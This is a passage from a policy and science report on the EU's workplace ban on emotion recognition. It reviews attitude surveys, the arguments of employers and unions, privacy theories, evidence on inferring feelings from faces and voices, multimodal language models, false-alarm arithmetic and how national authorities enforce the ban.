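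People from the groups that the researchers oversampled made up 71.7% of those who saw no benefit, but also 79.4% of those who hoped for early detection of health problems. The first figure therefore does not show that these groups were more hostile to the technology. They may have had both more to gain and more to lose from it.

*Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, a draft paper by Roemmich and Andalibi, analyses ratings from the same survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It compares a representative sample of 300 people with 385 people from minority groups, across 56 scenarios at work and in health care. Every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality, yet participants generally judged the inferences unfavourably. They were more positive when an employer wanted to support mental health at group level, improve its mental health services or make the workplace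 safer, and more negative when it wanted to diagnose individuals.

Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber asked nearly 600 people in the US how comfortable they were with emotion inference in 11 settings, from border control to children's toys. *Feeling unheard* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2025) reports that comfort was low in all of them, though highest in health care. People of colour were more comfortable than white respondents in most settings, but not in job interviews or public spaces. In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), Andalibi also reports on interviews with 14 job seekers who had been through automated video interviews. They liked only that they could do the interview remotely and in their own time, which does not require AI.

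Across the studies, Americans disliked having employers infer their emotions, even for purposes that sound helpful. However, the studies all come from one research group and mostly measure attitudes to imagined systems. They do not show how much emotion recognition changes stress or performance. Participants' attitudes also varied with the purpose, which fits poorly with the claim that the inference is equally wrong whatever it is for.

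### The case for tested tools and willing users

Supporters of emotion recognition want to meet real needs. Some accidents happen because nobody notices that a worker is unfit to operate a machine, and people in distress often hide it until they are seriously ill. Managers also judge moods all the time, and nobody tests how well they do it, whereas software could be tested. Supporters therefore see an inaccurate product as a reason to demand better evidence, not to ban the whole technology.

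Andalibi's article in Interactions summarises analyses of 229 companies that sell emotion recognition for employment and of 86 patent applications. The companies and inventors present the technology as a way to hire without bias, find the best candidates, and improve both performance and well-being. Wenco, a mining technology company, markets its brain-wave headband as a safety tool. Call-centre vendors offer coaching during live calls, and even the Commission's Guidelines allow some training uses.

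Help for autistic people is probably the strongest example. Rosalind Picard, who founded the field of affective computing in the 1990s, and Rana el Kaliouby worked on wearable aids that would interpret other people's expressions for autistic users. The two later founded the company Affectiva. Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford University tested a similar aid in a randomised trial of 71 autistic children, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2019. One group used smart glasses at home that recognised family members' expressions and told the child which emotion they showed. After six weeks, these children had improved more on a standard measure of social behaviour than children who received only their usual therapy. Parents supplied the ratings and knew whether their child had the glasses, which may have biased their ratings.

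The user of such an aid receives the inference and benefits from it, and families in the trial had volunteered. Some vendors also care about consent. El Kaliouby has said that Affectiva turned down a $40 million investment because it would have meant working on surveillance, where people cannot opt in.

In California, employers have made a more practical case against AB 1883, the bill behind the state's 2026 law. *AB 1883* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the April draft, sets out the arguments on both sides. The League of California Cities and the California State Association of Counties sympathised with the bill's aims but feared that a court could read it as a blanket ban on routine tools. The draft defined a workplace surveillance tool as almost anything that collects data about workers, other than direct observation by a person.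 That includes security cameras, key fobs, ID badges, GPS trackers and platforms such as Slack.

The local governments were mainly worried about a separate clause, which forbade employers to use such tools to infer information about workers engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. A camera in a corridor inevitably films workers on their way to a union meeting. This is a serious objection to that clause, but it hardly affects the clause on emotions, because a tool such as a key fob does not reveal how its owner feels. The committee thought that recent amendments had dealt with many of the concerns. The amended draft allowed surveillance tools in general and prohibited particular inferences, although it kept a separate restriction on facial recognition.

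A business coalition that included TechNet and the California Grocers Association listed uses it considered legitimate, including software that detects shouting or calls for help and tools that spot unsafe driving, identify thieves or flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Few of these uses require inferring an emotion. A microphone can detect a shout by its loudness, and a car can detect swerving without inferring whether the driver is angry. Software that flags inappropriate behaviour comes closest, because it might analyse an employee's tone of voice. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, argued that employers could achieve all such goals just as well by other means.

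Unions replied that tools sold to help workers easily become ways to control them. The California Federation of Labor Unions described software from Verint, formerly Cogito, that monitored whether call-centre workers for MetLife and Humana sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors received a report on which workers had needed the most prompts, so the coaching system also ranked workers. Wenco's headband raises a similar problem, because its stated purpose is to warn the wearer, but the employer owns the data and can configure its own reports.

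Andalibi replies that vendors promise to solve the same problems that workers expect the technology to cause. Monitoring meant to improve performance makes people anxious and distracts them, and monitoring meant to improve well-being forces them to manage their expressions all day. She adds that poor well-being at work has structural causes, which emotion scores don't change.

The employers' position is weakest on consent. Families who try smart glasses can stop using them, but an employee who refuses to wear a headband may have to explain the refusal to the person who sets their shifts. Testing the tools would not solve this problem. The business coalition partly conceded the point when it accepted that rules could limit how employers use the tools and when the results may count against a worker.

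### Regulating what people do with an inference

Three bodies of work on privacy support regulating use. None is mainly about emotion recognition, and they differ on what to regulate, but all imply that the same inference can be acceptable for one person to use but not for another.

Daniel Solove, an American law professor, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) against laws that protect data by category. The GDPR, for example, gives extra protection to data about health, religion and sexual orientation. Solove thinks such lists are arbitrary, omit data that can do as much damage, and stop working once computers can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. If grocery purchases reveal a pregnancy, the law must either treat purchases as health data, which would make nearly everything sensitive, or ignore the inference, which would make the protection easy to avoid. He would base protection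 on the harm and risk that each use of data creates.

This argument applies to Andalibi's proposal that US law should treat emotion data as sensitive. She would include inferences drawn from behavior, such as liking posts about depression on social media. But music choices, sleeping hours and typing speed also hint at how a person feels, so her category could cover most of what a phone records. The law would then apply to both a music app that picks slower songs in the evening and an employer looking for discontented staff.

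Solove's reasoning also counts against the Commission's distinction between biometric data and text. A supervisor who learns that an agent is frustrated can use that knowledge in the same ways whether it came from the agent's chat messages or voice. Rights groups also criticise the distinction, but they would widen the ban, whereas Solove's approach would start from the harm.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford focus on the quality of the inference. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they argue that European law gives people considerable control over the data they provide but little over the conclusions that companies draw from them. They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would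 have to justify three things:

- that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision in question
- that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The person concerned could then challenge an inference that they considered unreasonable.

Suppose a bank wants to use the irritation in call-center agents' voices to decide on bonuses. The vendor might supply low error rates for every accent and age group, which would satisfy the third condition. To meet the other two, the bank would still have to explain why irritation should affect a bonus if the agent solved the caller's problem, and why it should judge attitudes by tone of voice at all. Employers who ask only for validated tools address only the third condition. The proposal also partly answers Marda and Jakubowska's point that nobody can disprove an emotion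 score, because the company has to justify the method before anyone needs to contest a result.

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Helen Nissenbaum sets out her theory of contextual integrity, arguing that every social setting has norms for the flow of information and that a flow that breaks them violates privacy. Describing a flow means specifying who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. A therapist who tells a patient's employer about the patient's anxiety passes on the same information the patient shared, but to a different recipient and on different terms. A new practice that breaks old norms is suspect, but it can be justified if it serves the setting's purposes and values better than those norms do.

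Roemmich and colleagues use this theory to interpret their interviews. The social worker who accepted staff surveys but not automatic monitoring would have revealed the same kind of information in both cases, but in a survey she decided what to pass on. Roemmich and Andalibi criticise the theory for omitting the purpose of an inference from Nissenbaum's five elements. Purpose strongly affected people's judgements in their survey, so they propose adding it as a sixth. They also warn that existing norms tend to reflect the views of dominant groups.

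Rights groups object, with good reason, that misuse is hard to detect under all three approaches. An agent who misses a promotion cannot tell whether an emotion score played a part. EPIC warns that employers could use such scores to find dissatisfied workers, lay them off and cite the scores as the reason. It also describes how monitoring can expand beyond its original purpose. Some schools introduced software to prevent self-harm and then used it to track searches about sexual orientation, which revealed students' orientation to their parents. Even a perfectly enforced rule about use would come too late for employees who already guard their expressions because they know software is analysing them.

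### Supporting the ban at work but not everywhere

Someone who would rather regulate use can accept much of that reply and still support the ban at work, even without thinking the inference is wrong in itself. An employer has the power over employees that Recital 44 describes, and it also controls the evidence of how it reached its decisions. Rules about use are therefore likely to fail at work, and banning the inference is a simpler way to prevent the harm.

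American law has a precedent for restricting emotion inference at work. As Roemmich and colleagues note, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 banned most private employers from using lie detectors. Government employers can still use them, and the law does not ban lie detection in general. It restricts a doubtful test in a relationship where people would find it hard to say no.

The same reasoning leads to different answers in other settings. If a woman with panic attacks wears a sensor that warns her of the next one, she receives the inference herself and can take the sensor off. A ban would deprive her of the warning without protecting her from anyone. The law can instead prohibit the manufacturer from selling her readings to an insurer. If a shop analyses customers' faces, the answer would depend on whether it uses the results to improve its displays or to raise prices for people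 who look desperate. At the border, travellers cannot refuse and rarely learn how officers decided, so a supporter of use rules has good reason to side with Access Now and extend the ban to borders.

Limiting the ban to workplaces and schools already follows this logic, if the Future of Privacy Forum is right that the imbalance of power was the main reason for the limit. Excluding text is inconsistent with it, because an employer gains the same power from an emotion score whether the software analysed a voice or an email. A lawmaker who copied the ban to a new field would need to ask whether the same imbalance exists there, and whether rules about use could work instead.

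### Four disputed questions

Everyone argues about whether the technology works, but some positions depend more on the answer than others. Vendors and employers depend on it most, because poor test results could defeat the case for permission. For Wachter and Mittelstadt, accuracy is one of three conditions. EPIC would oppose the technology even if it worked perfectly, so good results would not by themselves defeat the case for a ban. It also matters what the tests measure, because a system might reliably detect a raised voice, or predict how observers would describe a face, without showing what the person feels.

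People also disagree about whether anyone can enforce a ban. In principle, a ban is easier to enforce than a rule about use, because an inspector has to find the software and establish what it infers, but does not have to trace its influence on a decision such as a promotion. That advantage disappears if inspectors never look for the software, or if employees do not know that there is anything to report. Supporters of use rules back the workplace ban largely because they expect it to be easier to enforce, so evidence that it is not would weaken their reason for preferring it. Employers can argue that an unenforced ban penalises only the companies that comply.

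Another uncertainty is whether companies stop inferring emotions or switch to substitutes. A vendor might drop voice analysis and score the transcript, or rename "frustration" as "call quality". Rights groups would see such a switch as a reason to extend the ban to text and other data. Solove could take it to confirm that rules based on types of data invite evasion. Vendors might say it proves the demand is real and that the law should set standards for meeting it. If companies instead gave up the products and managed without them, that would be the best evidence for EPIC's claim that nobody needed them.

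The views differ most over services that cannot work without the inference. A call centre can switch off voice scoring and still answer calls, so under a ban it loses only the scores. But a tutor has to notice when a student is confused, and an AI assistant that explains something again more simply has in effect concluded that the user did not understand. If a useful answer depends on that kind of inference, banning the inference would ban the service or make it worse. The law could still regulate whether the assistant stores the conclusion, shows it to an employer or uses it to sell something. Someone who thinks the inference is wrong in itself would have to explain why briefly adjusting an answer is different from putting a score on a supervisor's dashboard, or accept a worse assistant.

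## Whether emotions can be read from faces and voices

Software can detect a smile, and it can often predict which emotion an onlooker would see in it. It is much less certain that software can tell what the smiling person feels, and most published accuracy figures do not measure this. The official reasons for the ban, given in Recital 44, include doubt that software can infer feelings, so it matters what each study measured.

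### Building a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. To build one for emotions, developers collect clips of faces or voices, pay people to label each clip with an emotion, and train a model to predict the labels. In older systems, engineers chose the features, such as the pitch of a voice or the height of the eyebrows, and the model learned how much weight to give each one. Newer systems mostly use neural networks, which learn the features from the pixels or sound.

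*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) describes one such network. Its developers gathered 247,292 clips of faces from YouTube. English speakers in India then chose every label that fitted each face, giving 342,546 ratings, fewer than 1.5 per clip on average. The network receives up to one second of video at six frames per second. It converts each frame into 1,024 numbers that describe the face, tracks how they change, and produces 30 scores, one for each label. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to bring its scores closer to the raters' choices.

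Each score predicts the share of raters who would choose that label. A score of 0.7 for anger means about 70% of raters would probably call the face angry, which is different from a 70% chance that the person is angry. Nobody asked the people in the clips what they felt. The labels record observers' guesses, so a network that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce the observers' mistakes.

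Commercial developers use the same basic method, according to the 2020 Scientific American feature *Expression of Doubt*. Affectiva said it had trained its software on more than 7 million faces from 87 countries and that its accuracy was "in the 90th percentile", but it declined to comment on the underlying science. The psychologist Paul Ekman, whose work since the 1960s did most to popularise the idea of universal facial expressions, wrote to several large software companies to ask for evidence that their products worked, but got no answer.

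### Movements, labels and feelings

A product that "reads emotions" might be doing any of three things, and each needs a different test.

| What the software reports | What a test compares it with | Legal at work, on the Commission's interpretation? |
|---|---|---|
| A movement: "the corners of the mouth rose" | The judgement of trained coders | Yes |
| A label: "observers would call this voice angry" | Observers' labels for new clips | No |
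| A feeling: "this agent is angry" | At best, the agent's own report | No |

Movements are the easiest to check. Coders use the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks facial expressions into small muscle movements such as raising the inner brow, and software can learn from their codes. Labels are also easy to check, since developers can hold back some labelled clips and test how well the software predicts their labels.

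Researchers have no comparable way to check what someone feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that bodily measures such as heart rate do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another, so researchers have to rely on people's own reports, on observers, or on the assumption that a certain event causes a certain emotion. Self-reports can be wrong too, but they come closest to what vendors claim to detect. Barrett and her co-authors object to calling a match with any of these standards "accuracy", because it measures how far people's judgements agree.

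### How often angry people scowl

The editors of a psychology journal asked Barrett's group, whose members disagreed with one another, to review the evidence on facial expressions. The group read around 1,000 papers over two and a half years, concentrating on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, the emotions researchers have studied most.

Inferring anger from a scowl means estimating the probability that a scowling person is angry. For that to work, scowls must meet standards of reliability, specificity and generalisability. The doubts in Recital 44 rest on these three standards. Barrett's group used the same three to judge the evidence, which suggests that lawmakers drew on the group's review.

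People do not reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion. In *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Otherwise they might cry, smile or widen their eyes. One study in the review filmed 55 judo fighters who had just won a match. Only eight produced the kind of smile that supposedly shows genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. In that study and a second one, having an audience to interact with predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they were.

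Researchers know much less about specificity, because most studies do not report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion associated with it. People also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. On generalisability, Barrett and colleagues found no study that systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies. Westerners associate a wide-eyed gasp with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as a threat.

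Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results of many studies. The complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion in about 13% of cases, and the figure rose to 23% when partial expressions were included. The average correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 2019 review had used an earlier version of this analysis, so the two are not independent.

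Other psychologists drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. In a comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), they call the association substantial, up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also argue that the meta-analysis left out studies, including some on amusement, that would have strengthened the association.

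Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that faces and feelings are connected. But differences in feeling then account for only about 9% of the variation in expression, which is far too little to judge how a particular employee feels at a given moment.

The psychologists Jessica Tracy and Disa Sauter complain that the 2019 review caricatured their position. Sauter says she knows of no emotion researcher who believes that each emotion has exactly one facial expression. She and Tracy want finer categories, with joy, pride and compassion separate from general happiness. Their complaint may well be fair, but it doesn't justify a product that reports "anger" whenever it detects a scowl. Ekman, Tracy's ally on universality, was as sceptical of the companies as Barrett was.

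Actors also vary in how they express the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyses photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with at least moderate reliability and specificity. Other participants judged the emotion differently when they saw the scenario as well as the face.

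### Six million videos

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Cowen and Keltner (2020). *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* used 6 million videos from 144 countries to test whether people in different parts of the world make similar faces in similar situations.

Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* explains the method. English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, and a neural network learned to predict 16 of their labels. A second network assigned social contexts, such as weddings, weightlifting or fireworks, to 3 million videos. Because the faces in the videos might have influenced that network, a third assigned contexts to another 3 million using only titles and descriptions. The researchers then checked which expressions went with which contexts in each of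 12 world regions.

The associations were 70% preserved across the regions. For example, the "triumph" face was common at sporting events everywhere, and the "pain" face was common during weightlifting. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker when contexts were taken from the text alone.

Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study, called it "absolutely a step forward" because it used moving images and took context into account. But she objected that all the raters came from one culture and had to choose from a list of emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl". She thought that the network could have learned the raters' beliefs and that it would be premature to use such results to judge people.

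Her objection applies more to the names of the expressions than to the regularity the study found. Even if "triumph" is the wrong word, the network found much the same facial pattern at sporting events in very different regions, so it is hard to argue that expressions are mostly local custom. But the study did not measure feelings, as Cowen acknowledged: "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". A fan who cheers with the crowd may be elated, relieved or being polite.

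Later work partly answered the complaint about raters from a single culture. For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from photographs and rate them in their own languages for 48 emotions and mental states. Using a neural network that predicted these ratings from facial movements, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. The result again concerns the labels people give to faces, not what the people in the photographs felt.

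### When researchers ask people what they feel

A 2024 study by Cowen and colleagues tested whether people's faces reveal what they feel. Several of its authors work at Hume AI, which develops emotion AI. Participants watched short videos of births, accidents, practical jokes and other events while a webcam recorded their faces, and they reported the emotions they felt. The researchers collected 45,231 recordings of reactions to 2,185 videos and tried to predict the reported emotions from the faces.

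When the software used one person's recording to predict how people in that country felt about the video on average, the correlation was only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Averaging the expressions of many viewers raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80, because it evened out differences between individuals.

Aleix Martinez, one of Barrett's co-authors, has conceded that software might reveal something about a group's average response. An average is useful to an advertiser who wants to know whether an audience enjoyed a commercial, but much less useful to an employer, who wants to know about a particular employee. The study cannot show how accurately a face reveals one person's feelings, because the researchers could not estimate how reliable each person's report was. They did find that people's own faces predicted their reports better than other people's faces did.

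The software also worked poorly across countries at first. Predictions from a model trained on American faces had a correlation of 0.01 with the feelings of Japanese viewers, which is no better than guessing. Japanese participants made similar facial movements, but mostly less intensely. Once the researchers adjusted for the typical intensity in each country, the correlation rose to 0.67. This supports Cowen's view that expressions have largely shared meanings, though the Japanese sample had only 61 people.

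A workplace product would need a similar adjustment, and it is not obvious how an employer could make one. To make the tool fairer, the employer would have to collect more personal data, either by identifying each employee's cultural group or by recording everyone for long enough to establish what is normal for them. The study's participants had also been told to "use your face expressively", because some people in the pilot had suppressed their reactions. Employees who want to hide their feelings from a supervisor will do the same.

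### Voices

Call-centre software analyses voices, and researchers usually describe the emotion in a voice along two dimensions, activation and valence. Activation runs from calm to excited, and people convey it mainly through the sound of the voice. Valence runs from negative to positive and depends more on the words. An irritated agent, for example, has high activation and negative valence.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026), El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost tested whether models trained on observers' labels could predict what speakers themselves reported. They trained the models on podcast recordings and applied them to two other collections. In the first, MuSE, speakers gave unscripted monologues of about two minutes and rated their own state immediately afterwards. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

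| MuSE recordings | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, from the sound of the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from the sound of the voice | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Valence, from a transcript (ModernBERT, a language model) | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The model could predict fairly well whether a speaker would sound agitated to others, but not at all whether the speaker felt agitated. A vendor who tested the product only against observers' ratings would report the middle column and never discover that the product can't detect what speakers feel.

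Human listeners did no better in MuSE, where their ratings of activation did not agree with the speakers' own ratings either, and their ratings of valence agreed only moderately, at about 0.3. This supports the complaint that managers, too, misjudge moods. It also means that developers cannot solve the problem by hiring more people to label clips.

Results were much better on the second collection, IEMOCAP, where agreement with the speakers' own ratings of activation was 0.53. Those speakers were acting, however, and they rated themselves only after watching the recordings, so they were judging their performances partly as an observer would.

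The models did best when people talked about things that mattered to them. A language model rated the personal significance of each passage from 1 to 5. Agreement for its valence predictions reached 0.8 on the most significant passages in MuSE but fell to nearly zero on the least significant. An agent reading out a refund policy is probably closer to the bottom of that scale. If so, software would work best on the conversations that employees most want to keep private and worst on routine calls.

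The ban covers tone of voice but not written words. In these results, the models could not predict how agitated speakers felt from their tone of voice, and they predicted at least valence (how positive or negative speakers felt) somewhat better from transcripts. Concern about accuracy alone would not justify drawing the line there, although even the transcript results are too weak for judging individuals.

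### Earlier tests of commercial products

Two studies from before 2021 shaped much of the debate about commercial tools. In 2020, Damien Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial classifiers on 937 videos. The classifiers identified the intended emotion in 48% to 62% of cases, and human observers did better. The best classifiers came close to the humans on posed expressions, but all did worse on spontaneous ones.

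Lauren Rhue's 2018 study compared the emotion scores that two products gave to photographs of 400 professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's software rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. The photographs did not reveal what any player felt, but consistently scoring similar smiles differently by race is a fault regardless.

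Both studies tested products that vendors have since changed or withdrawn, so the figures do not describe current software. But the cause of the bias Rhue found could easily persist. If raters see more anger in Black faces, a model trained on their labels will reproduce that bias, and a test against similar labels will not reveal the error.

Audio products have also given false alarms. EPIC describes a detector of aggressive voices that American schools bought and that the news organisation ProPublica tested in 2019. Its developers had trained it in a Dutch pub district, and in schools, cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off.

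### Language models that see and hear

Since about 2023, developers have built language models that accept images, sound and video as well as text. These multimodal models can analyze a face together with the words, tone of voice and surroundings. This addresses a central criticism in the 2019 review, that software analyzing only facial movements would remain incomplete at best.

These models also make emotion recognition much easier to build. As *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) explains, a user can describe the task in ordinary language, without collecting training data or buying special hardware. A manager could upload a recorded video meeting to a general-purpose model and ask who seemed unhappy.

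Multimodal models have become good at predicting how a situation makes people feel. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) compares models' emotion ratings of video clips with those of human viewers. The models reproduced much of the overall pattern, including which emotions tend to occur together, but their ratings of individual clips did not match the viewers' ratings. Older models often failed to recognise what was in a clip.

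Inferring emotion from context is a different skill from reading a face. A model shown a funeral can infer that the mourners are probably sad without analyzing anyone's expression. It will often be right, but it will miss the mourner who is relieved, and employers who pay for emotion recognition are usually interested in such exceptions.

Models may also report emotional details that the evidence does not support. *EmotionHallucer* (2025) tests for these errors, known as hallucinations, partly by pairing true statements about the psychology of emotion with false versions. It found emotion hallucinations in current models but did not establish their causes. Possible causes include flawed training data and a failure to connect sound with images. A fluent explanation may make such an error more persuasive, since a supervisor may trust "her voice tightened when you mentioned the rota" more than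 a score alone.

The number of benchmarks for emotion recognition is growing. *MME-Emotion* (2025) evaluates multimodal models on a range of emotional tasks, and the survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) cites new tests of empathy and multi-turn spoken conversation. Models have improved rapidly since 2025, so the older scores probably understate what the best ones can do now. But a higher score is weak evidence that a model can tell what people feel if the correct answers come from observers. In the most useful evaluation, researchers would record people during ordinary work, ask them privately how they felt at the time, and compare the models' answers with theirs.

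Multimodal models also make compliance harder to check. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* warns that it is hard to trace which features of the input led to an answer. On the Commission's interpretation, an employer may infer frustration from an agent's words but not from the agent's voice. If a model receives the whole recording and answers "frustrated", neither the employer nor an inspector can easily tell whether it relied on the words or the voice. The simplest safeguard is to give the model only a transcript.

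### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate tool gives mostly false alerts if the emotion it looks for is rare. Suppose call-centre software checks 1,000 segments of calls, and the agent is angry in 5% of them. If the software catches 80% of the angry segments and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it produces 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its alerts are false.

- Of the 50 angry segments, it flags 40.
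- Of the 950 other segments, it flags 95.
- The supervisor receives 135 alerts, of which 40 are right, or about 30%.

A vendor could describe this product as almost 90% accurate because it classifies 895 of the 1,000 segments correctly, but software that never raised an alert would be 95% accurate.

The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how common anger is. If agents were angry in 20% of segments, two-thirds of the alerts would be right, but if they were angry in 1%, only about 7% would be. If agents were angry in the original 5% of segments, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% for nine out of ten alerts to be right. The missing data on specificity matter because without them, an employer cannot use a study of how often angry people scowl to work out how often a scowl means anger.

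False alarms may also affect some people more than others. The software would still flag about ten of every hundred segments from an agent who never gets angry. If it were twice as likely to misjudge a particular accent, it would flag about twenty from a colleague with that accent who also never gets angry.

Employers could use monthly averages instead of single alerts, as vendors might suggest, but this would help only with random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Software that mistakes a naturally loud voice for anger will do so every day, and a month of data would only make the supervisor more confident in the wrong reading. The high correlations in Cowen's study came from averaging across many people, which does not show that averaging many recordings of one person works equally well.

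The harm from false alerts depends on how the employer uses them. If an alert offers the agent a short break, 95 unnecessary offers do little harm, and the tool finds most of the people who need one. If every alert counts against the agent in an appraisal, most of the penalties are undeserved. All these figures also depend on knowing which agents were really angry. If observers made that judgement, "right" means only that an observer would agree with the software.

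### If accuracy became high

Suppose future software caught 95% of angry segments and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. At the same 5% rate of anger, about 83% of its alerts would be correct. That would be a great improvement, but one alert in six would still flag an agent who was not angry. If the software also worked equally well across accents and cultures, the scientific part of the argument in Recital 44 would be much weaker.

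Even if emotion recognition became accurate, the objection about power would remain, and employees would find the readings harder to contest. An employee can now cite Barrett to argue that the technology is unreliable, but would have little to say against a tool that was nearly always right.

Accurate readings could also lead to discrimination, although Recital 44 attributes the risk mainly to unreliable ones. A woman whose colleagues harass her may be more distressed at work than they are, and an employee with depression may be sadder. An employer that rewarded cheerfulness would penalise both based on correct data. EPIC adds that a system that correctly identified an emotion might still not identify its cause. An angry call-centre agent could be angry with the caller, the software or the supervisor.

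High accuracy would probably also require more intrusion on people's privacy. To learn how faces express emotion in context, Barrett and colleagues recommend studying individuals in depth, recording their movements, voice, gaze, bodily changes and surroundings across many situations. Volunteers can agree to this for research, but in an office it would amount to almost complete surveillance.

Lawmakers can restrict emotion recognition tools without first settling whether they work. The analysis of AB 1883 prepared for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "an open question" whether they work as advertised, but still described the uses the bill would prohibit as overly invasive. Oakland Privacy, which backed the bill, argued that privacy consists of how people feel on a given day, an argument that applies however accurate the tools are.

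Still, workers would lose more from the ban if emotion recognition became more accurate. A reliable warning of severe distress could prevent harm, so the refusal to exempt stress and burnout monitoring would be harder to defend, especially for a device that informed only the wearer. The ban's wording makes no exception for such a device when an employer provides it. Workers lose little from that omission today because the evidence that these tools work is weak, but if the tools became accurate, it would be the first thing to reconsider.

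Doubts about accuracy justify only part of the ban. A vendor could honestly sell software that reports only how angry a call-centre agent sounds to other people, since the evidence that this can be measured is fairly good. Call centres have an ordinary interest in this information because callers hear the agent's voice, whatever the agent feels. The Commission interprets the ban as covering this product too, because it counts an "angry attitude" as an emotion. The best defence of that choice is that a supervisor who reads "sounds angry" on a dashboard will often conclude that the agent is angry, and can act on that belief whether or not it is true.

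## How the ban is enforced

An authority that enforces the ban has to find the software, establish whose emotions it infers and from what data, and decide whether the vendor, the employer or both are responsible. Finding the software is the hardest of these tasks. The authority does not have to test whether the software reads emotions accurately, because the ban applies either way.

### From complaint to fine

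Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The complainant need not be the person whose emotions the software infers, so a union can complain about a call centre and a parent about a classroom camera. Under the GDPR, by contrast, people can normally complain only about the processing of their own data.

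Complaints go to a national authority. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, but member states are mainly responsible for enforcing the prohibitions. Staff of the EU's own institutions complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which can also fine those institutions.

Suppose a call-centre agent complains that her employer's call-quality software seems to react to her tone of voice. The authority can monitor the system remotely and demand the vendor's documentation, data sets and source code. The data sets may settle the matter quickly. If the vendor says the software measures only "vocal energy", but its raters labelled the training clips as angry or calm, the vendor will have trouble denying that the software infers emotions.

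Member states set the detailed rules for inspections. A 2024 draft of the Danish law, published by Folketinget, Denmark's parliament, let inspectors carry out technical examinations, bring independent experts and call on the police if necessary. It also let the authorities publish their decisions on prohibited practices. These decisions would help employers elsewhere, who have only the Commission's non-binding Guidelines to go by.

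An authority that finds a breach can demand corrective measures. For a banned feature, that would normally mean switching it off or taking it off the market. The authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states of its decision.

The authority can also impose a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*, a guide for compliance officers, says that these figures are ceilings and that actual fines depend on the case. The 7% figure is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 of the Act sets the ceiling at the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000.

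None of this money goes to the agent who complained. If she wants compensation, she has to claim it under the GDPR or employment law.

### Which countries have an authority

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most were late. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points included only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament research note (Marcelin, 2026). Three of those eight designations (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) still awaited final adoption in April. The Commission can open a formal infringement procedure against member states that missed the deadline, and can eventually take them to court.

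The list makes the situation look worse than it was, because it omits Denmark, where a law of 14 May 2025 had already put the Agency for Digital Government in charge of the emotion recognition ban. According to its guide to the prohibitions, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, the agency supervises five of them and the Danish data protection authority supervises two others.

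By September 2026, almost every member state had at least decided who would enforce the ban. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies in the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. About two-thirds of the countries divide enforcement among existing regulators, such as those for finance, telecoms and data protection. Eight give most of it to one body. Only Bulgaria and Iceland had no defined structure.

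| Country | Position in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
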